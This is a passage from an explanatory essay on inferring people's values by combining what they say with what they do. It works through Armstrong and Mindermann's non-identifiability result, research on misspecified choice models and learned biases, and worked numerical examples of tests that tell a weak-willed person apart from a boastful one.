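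Researchers can also adapt the generic-agent comparison. Suppose Ines predicts that she will work late on most evenings before a deadline and on few others, and her calendar shows that she was right. If her colleagues do the same, her prediction is accurate but contains little information about her in particular. An analyst could test whether she knows something specific to herself by checking whether her predictions are more accurate than predictions based on her colleagues' evenings. The questionnaire studies that correlate people's values with their behavior partly do this already, because they measure how people differ from one another.

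The size of the gap in models doesn't apply to people, so a correlation of 0.04 is no reason to doubt that Ines can predict her own evenings. She remembers hundreds of them and has felt tired or guilty afterwards, while a model asked about itself in a new conversation usually has no record of what it did in earlier ones. When researchers gave a model such a record, its predictions about itself improved, though a separate model made better use of the record.

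Models also vary too little to stand in for a population. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen et al., 2026) compared 106 models with about 95,000 respondents to the World Values Survey. Most models were further from their closest country than the two most different countries were from each other, and the models clustered tightly together. Testing 20 similar models therefore gives much less independent evidence than testing 20 people.

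It can even be unclear whose values a model is stating. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a pattern of internal activity in the model Gemma 3 27B that predicted which tasks it would choose. Strengthening or weakening this pattern largely determined which of two tasks the model picked. The pattern was normally stronger for harmless tasks than for harmful ones, but this reversed when the model was instructed to play an evil character. A questionnaire and a dilemma can likewise lead a model to play somewhat different characters. Its statements and choices would then conflict even though each accurately reflected the character that produced it. People also behave differently at work and at home, but a sentence of instructions rarely reverses what they want.

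For the same reason, asking again works differently for models. When Ines thinks about her late evenings and decides to leave earlier, she can remember the decision next week and try to keep it. A model that resolves a conflict in one conversation will usually start the next one without that resolution, unless someone trains the model on it or adds it to the instructions.

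## Whether the data can show which source is wrong

Every method that combines people's statements with their behavior needs a choice model of how people's values turn into actions and a reporting model of how they turn into answers. For example, the odds that Ines puts privacy above convenience depended on how reliable the designer assumed her statements and choices to be. If a system could learn both models from the data, it could determine for itself which source to correct.

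### One record, three explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behavior alone can't reveal what a person wants. They describe a person as a reward function paired with a planner, their term for a choice model. The planner contains all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the actions the pair produces.

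Suppose someone can read or watch videos each evening, and always watches videos. At least three pairs fit this record perfectly.

| Explanation | Reward for reading | Reward for videos | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 0 | 1 | Takes the action with the highest reward |
| Contrary | 0 | −1 | Takes the action with the lowest reward |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Watches videos whatever the rewards are |

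All three explanations predict the same evening behavior, but they differ on what would help the person. A system should suggest videos to the rational person and reading to the contrary one, and neither would help the indifferent person.

Any reward function can fit a person's behavior, because an observer can always pair it with a planner that ignores it and produces that behavior. Watching the person in more situations doesn't solve this, because the observer can explain any new behavior by adjusting the planner. If the observer knew that the person always chose optimally, behavior in enough different environments would narrow down the reward function.

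When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the pair. Any such program must contain enough information to reproduce the person's behavior. The three pairs in the table need very little more than that, so no other pair can be much simpler. The program for the rational pair, for example, only has to describe the behavior and assign a reward of 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else.

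The contrary pair is the rational pair with two minus signs, one on the reward function and one on the planner. Adding these minus signs to any pair, including the true one, gives another pair that predicts the same behavior. A common simplicity prior halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit of program length. If the minus signs add two bits, the pair with the exact opposite of the person's values is still a quarter as likely as the true pair.

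Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation people would find reasonable is more complex than these three, because it has to specify which acts are mistakes and how serious they are. This could be wrong. If minds combine goals with particular limitations, describing both, even at length, could still be the shortest way to reproduce someone's behavior. But the version with two minus signs would be almost as short.

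People constantly judge what others want, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" that they can't have learned from observation alone.

### Two speakers with the same record

A second source may help because people can say they would rather read, but the system then needs a model of how what people say relates to what they value, and that model can also be wrong. The following example illustrates how the problem extends to two sources, but it is not part of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem.

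Two hypothetical people, Vera and Max, both say they would rather read in the evening than watch videos, but both usually watch videos. Vera means what she says but lacks willpower. Max prefers videos and says otherwise because reading sounds more impressive.

Let v be how much more a person values reading than videos, t the pull of the videos when they are within reach, and s the satisfaction of being seen as a reader. With a rationality parameter of 1, the noisily rational formula gives

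P(reads) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(v − t)))

P(says "reading") = 1 / (1 + exp(−(v + s))).

| | Value of reading (v) | Temptation (t) | Vanity (s) | Says "reading" | Reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vera | 2 | 4 | 0 | 88% | 12% |
| Max | −2 | 0 | 4 | 88% | 12% |

A thousand more answers and evenings would only confirm that v + s = 2 and v − t = −2, which are two equations with three unknowns. Subtracting the second from the first gives s + t = 4, so the data show the total distortion but not how much of it is in words and how much in acts. A third person with no preference (v = 0) and a distortion of 2 in each source would fit equally well. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help either, since Vera and Max each have one bias of the same size.

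A system that ignores both biases and pools equal numbers of answers and evenings will estimate v at 0, the same false indifference as in the toast and cake case. Using statements only to sort people doesn't help either, because that method assumes the same hidden traits drive answers and decisions, and would put Vera and Max in the same group.

### How wrong a choice model can be

If a system can't learn the right choice model from the record, an approximate one might be good enough. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) work out which errors in the model are harmless. They prove that the noisily rational model still identifies the best course of action if the person takes the best action more often than any other in each situation. The person's mistakes can otherwise follow any pattern.

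If the pull of the videos were 1 instead of 4, Vera would read on 73% of evenings, and the model would correctly infer that she prefers reading but underestimate how strongly. With a pull of 4, it infers that she prefers the videos. The model can therefore identify what people prefer if they sometimes give in to temptation, but not if they usually do. A model that assumes people always choose optimally cannot account for any mistakes.

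A system may also need to rank all possible courses of action, for instance because the best one is unavailable. Under the noisily rational model, the only error that leaves this ranking intact is a wrong rationality parameter. If the weights can take any size and the record is rich enough, a wrong parameter scales them all by the same factor, which preserves their order. In the earlier example of the driver, assuming 3 instead of 30 reversed the order of the weights because the observer saw only one pair of routes and required them to add up to 1. A wrong parameter can also reverse the ranking when a system pools two sources.

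Errors about how people discount the future are more dangerous. Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that an almost correct discount rate does not guarantee almost correct conclusions, contrary to what they expected in 2022.

Suppose watching videos until two in the morning brings 90 units of enjoyment tonight and takes away 100 tomorrow. Someone who counts tomorrow at 80% of tonight's value gains 90 − 80 = 10 and keeps watching. An observer who assumes 90% calculates a gain of 90 − 90 = 0 from the same rewards. To explain the person's behavior, the observer has to assume the videos bring 10 more units than they do. If the amounts were 900 and 1,000 and the person's other rewards stayed the same, the error would be 100, even though the observer's discount rate would be no less accurate.

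Mistakes about the consequences of actions can be just as serious. On a slippery grid, an agent that tries to move right might go straight right, up and right, or down and right, with equal probability. The average reward is 1 if every move earns 1, and also if going straight earns −1 and each diagonal earns 2. Behavior on this grid therefore can't show which reward function the agent has. But on a grid with good grip, where the agent always goes straight, the first function rewards moving right and the second penalizes it.

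These are worst-case results, so one bad pair of reward functions is enough to break a guarantee. Skalse and Abate suggest that ruling out some reward functions in advance might remove the bad cases, provided the true one isn't ruled out too. Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, also construct small biases that cause arbitrarily large errors, but they identify conditions under which the error in the inferred reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model of the person. Under those conditions, a more accurate model of the person would reliably lead to better inferences. Skalse and Abate object that this result assumes a single reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true in practice.

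A designer cannot learn from either result how wrong the model of a particular person is. In a longer study, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) conclude that nobody will realistically build an error-free choice model, except perhaps for very narrow tasks.

### Learning biases from examples

A system could learn people's biases instead of guessing them. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of why guessing is risky. A student starts writing a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work, but a system that looks for impulsiveness might conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night. It could then delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

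The researchers simulated 12 kinds of agents that move around a grid in search of rewards. Six chose without random noise. One of these was optimal, and the other five were biased, for example short-sighted or overconfident. The remaining six were noisy versions of the same agents. A neural network learned how each kind of agent plans, and the researchers used it to infer what each agent wanted. They measured how much of the maximum reward a perfect planner would collect by pursuing the inferred goals.

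| What the system assumes or learns | Average share of maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assumes the agent is optimal | 67.0% |
| Assumes the agent is noisily rational | 79.7% |
| Learns the biases from 7,000 tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learns biases and rewards together, starting from an optimal agent | 86.4% |
| Learns biases and rewards together, with no such starting point | 2.6% |

The last row shows Armstrong and Mindermann's problem in practice, since the network has no way to determine whether the agent is seeking rewards or avoiding them. Starting from an optimal agent solves this by assuming the real agent is nearly optimal. Both successful learning methods also assume an agent plans the same way across similar tasks.

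Shah and colleagues conclude that the benefit of learning biases is smaller than the loss from replacing an exact planner with a neural network. Their detailed results support this only for the six agents without random noise, where an exact planner that assumed optimal behavior averaged 96% and the network that learned from known rewards averaged 87%. For the six noisy agents, the exact planner averaged 48% and the network 92%.

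A later method avoids most of the loss. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a network to infer rewards directly from behavior, without modeling how the agent plans. It comes close to the highest possible score on Shah and colleagues' test. But it too needs examples of behavior with known rewards, and the people it later serves must behave the same way as those in the examples.

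For human values, those examples are hard to get. Researchers can pay people to reach a target in a game and study how they miss it, but those mistakes may have little in common with whatever keeps Vera from reading. To create examples from real evenings, someone would have to decide what each person truly wanted. The system would then learn to trust whichever source they used to decide, whether that was what people said or what they did.

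### Tests that separate Vera from Max

Changing a person's circumstances can reveal more than collecting more of the same data. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning (2026)* mentions such experiments as a possible way to identify what people want. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a poker player who calls a bet. She may want the money and think her opponent's hand is weak, or she may want to flatter him by losing and think his hand is strong. Seeing what she does when she knows his cards would help distinguish these explanations.

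An experiment can distinguish competing explanations only if they predict different responses to it. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies users who learn by trial and error. If an option succeeds 80% of the time but a user notices only half of the successes, the user acts exactly like an unbiased person whose option succeeds 40% of the time. The researchers prove that an observer who sees only the actions can do no better than chance at telling the two users apart.

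Users with confirmation bias, who explain away failures of an option they believe in, are easier to detect. The observer can make the option fail many times in a row, and an unbiased user will give up on it while a biased one will keep choosing it. But this test can't detect a user who overlooks half the successes, because a run of failures looks the same to that user as to anyone else.

To tell Vera and Max apart, a test has to weaken temptation or vanity, or make the person's values count for more. The table shows the percentages that the formulas above predict for each of them, not experimental results.

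| Test | Vera favors reading | Max favors reading |
|---|---|---|
| Public answer with nothing at stake | 88% | 88% |
| Ordinary evening | 12% | 12% |
| Private answer (s = 0) | 88% | 12% |
| Evening without the pull of the videos (t = 0) | 88% | 12% |
| Private, binding choice made that morning (s = 0, t = 0) | 88% | 12% |
| Public answer that decides how they spend the next month (v counts three times) | Over 99% | 12% |
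| Ordinary evening with a payment for reading worth 2 units | 50% | 50% |

The payment makes reading more attractive to both by the same amount, so it doesn't separate the two. Attaching consequences to a public answer does, because Max is then held to his boast.

One private answer in favor of reading multiplies the odds of Vera's explanation over Max's by 0.88 / 0.12, or about 7.4. If the person also reads on an evening without temptation, the factor rises to about 55. These figures assume that each test changes only what it is supposed to change. Max may want to impress himself as well as other people, in which case he would favor reading in private too. Putting the phone in another room removes some of the temptation, but it also makes videos less convenient, so someone who mildly prefers them might read instead. Several tests help because they are unlikely to fail in the same way. If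 private answers favored reading and evenings without temptation favored videos, neither Vera's explanation nor Max's would fit, and the system would need another one.

The system should have Vera choose between the two activities that morning and hold her to the choice, instead of waiting to see whether she asks for an app that blocks videos. The simulated agents of Shah and colleagues include naive ones, which don't foresee that they will give in to temptation, and sophisticated ones, which plan around it. A naive Vera would see no point in the app because she expects to read anyway, and her refusal would make her look like Max.

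### The assumption that remains

Even if every result matches Vera's column, a person with no weakness of will could have produced the same results. This person values reading 2 units more than videos when the videos are out of reach, but values videos 2 units more than reading when they are at hand. The 4-unit shift that comes from temptation in Vera's case is a change in this person's values. Since both explanations give the same percentage in every row, the tests can't show whether the pull of the videos interferes with the person's values or is one of them.

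To act on Vera's explanation, a system has to assume that people's values show in the choices they make privately, in advance and away from temptation, and not in the choices they make when tempted. This is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. Someone who trusts behavior could reject it and argue that people learn how much they want something only when it is in front of them.

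Tests also can't rule out the explanation with two minus signs, in which people avoid what they value, so the system has to assume that people generally pursue what they value. Hardly anyone would dispute that assumption, but people do disagree about whether an evening of videos is a lapse.

The system could not settle the matter by asking Vera which of her choices are lapses, because her answer could depend on when and how it asked. People's judgments of what counts as a mistake also vary. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky in which people disagreed about which choices in a gambling problem were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side.
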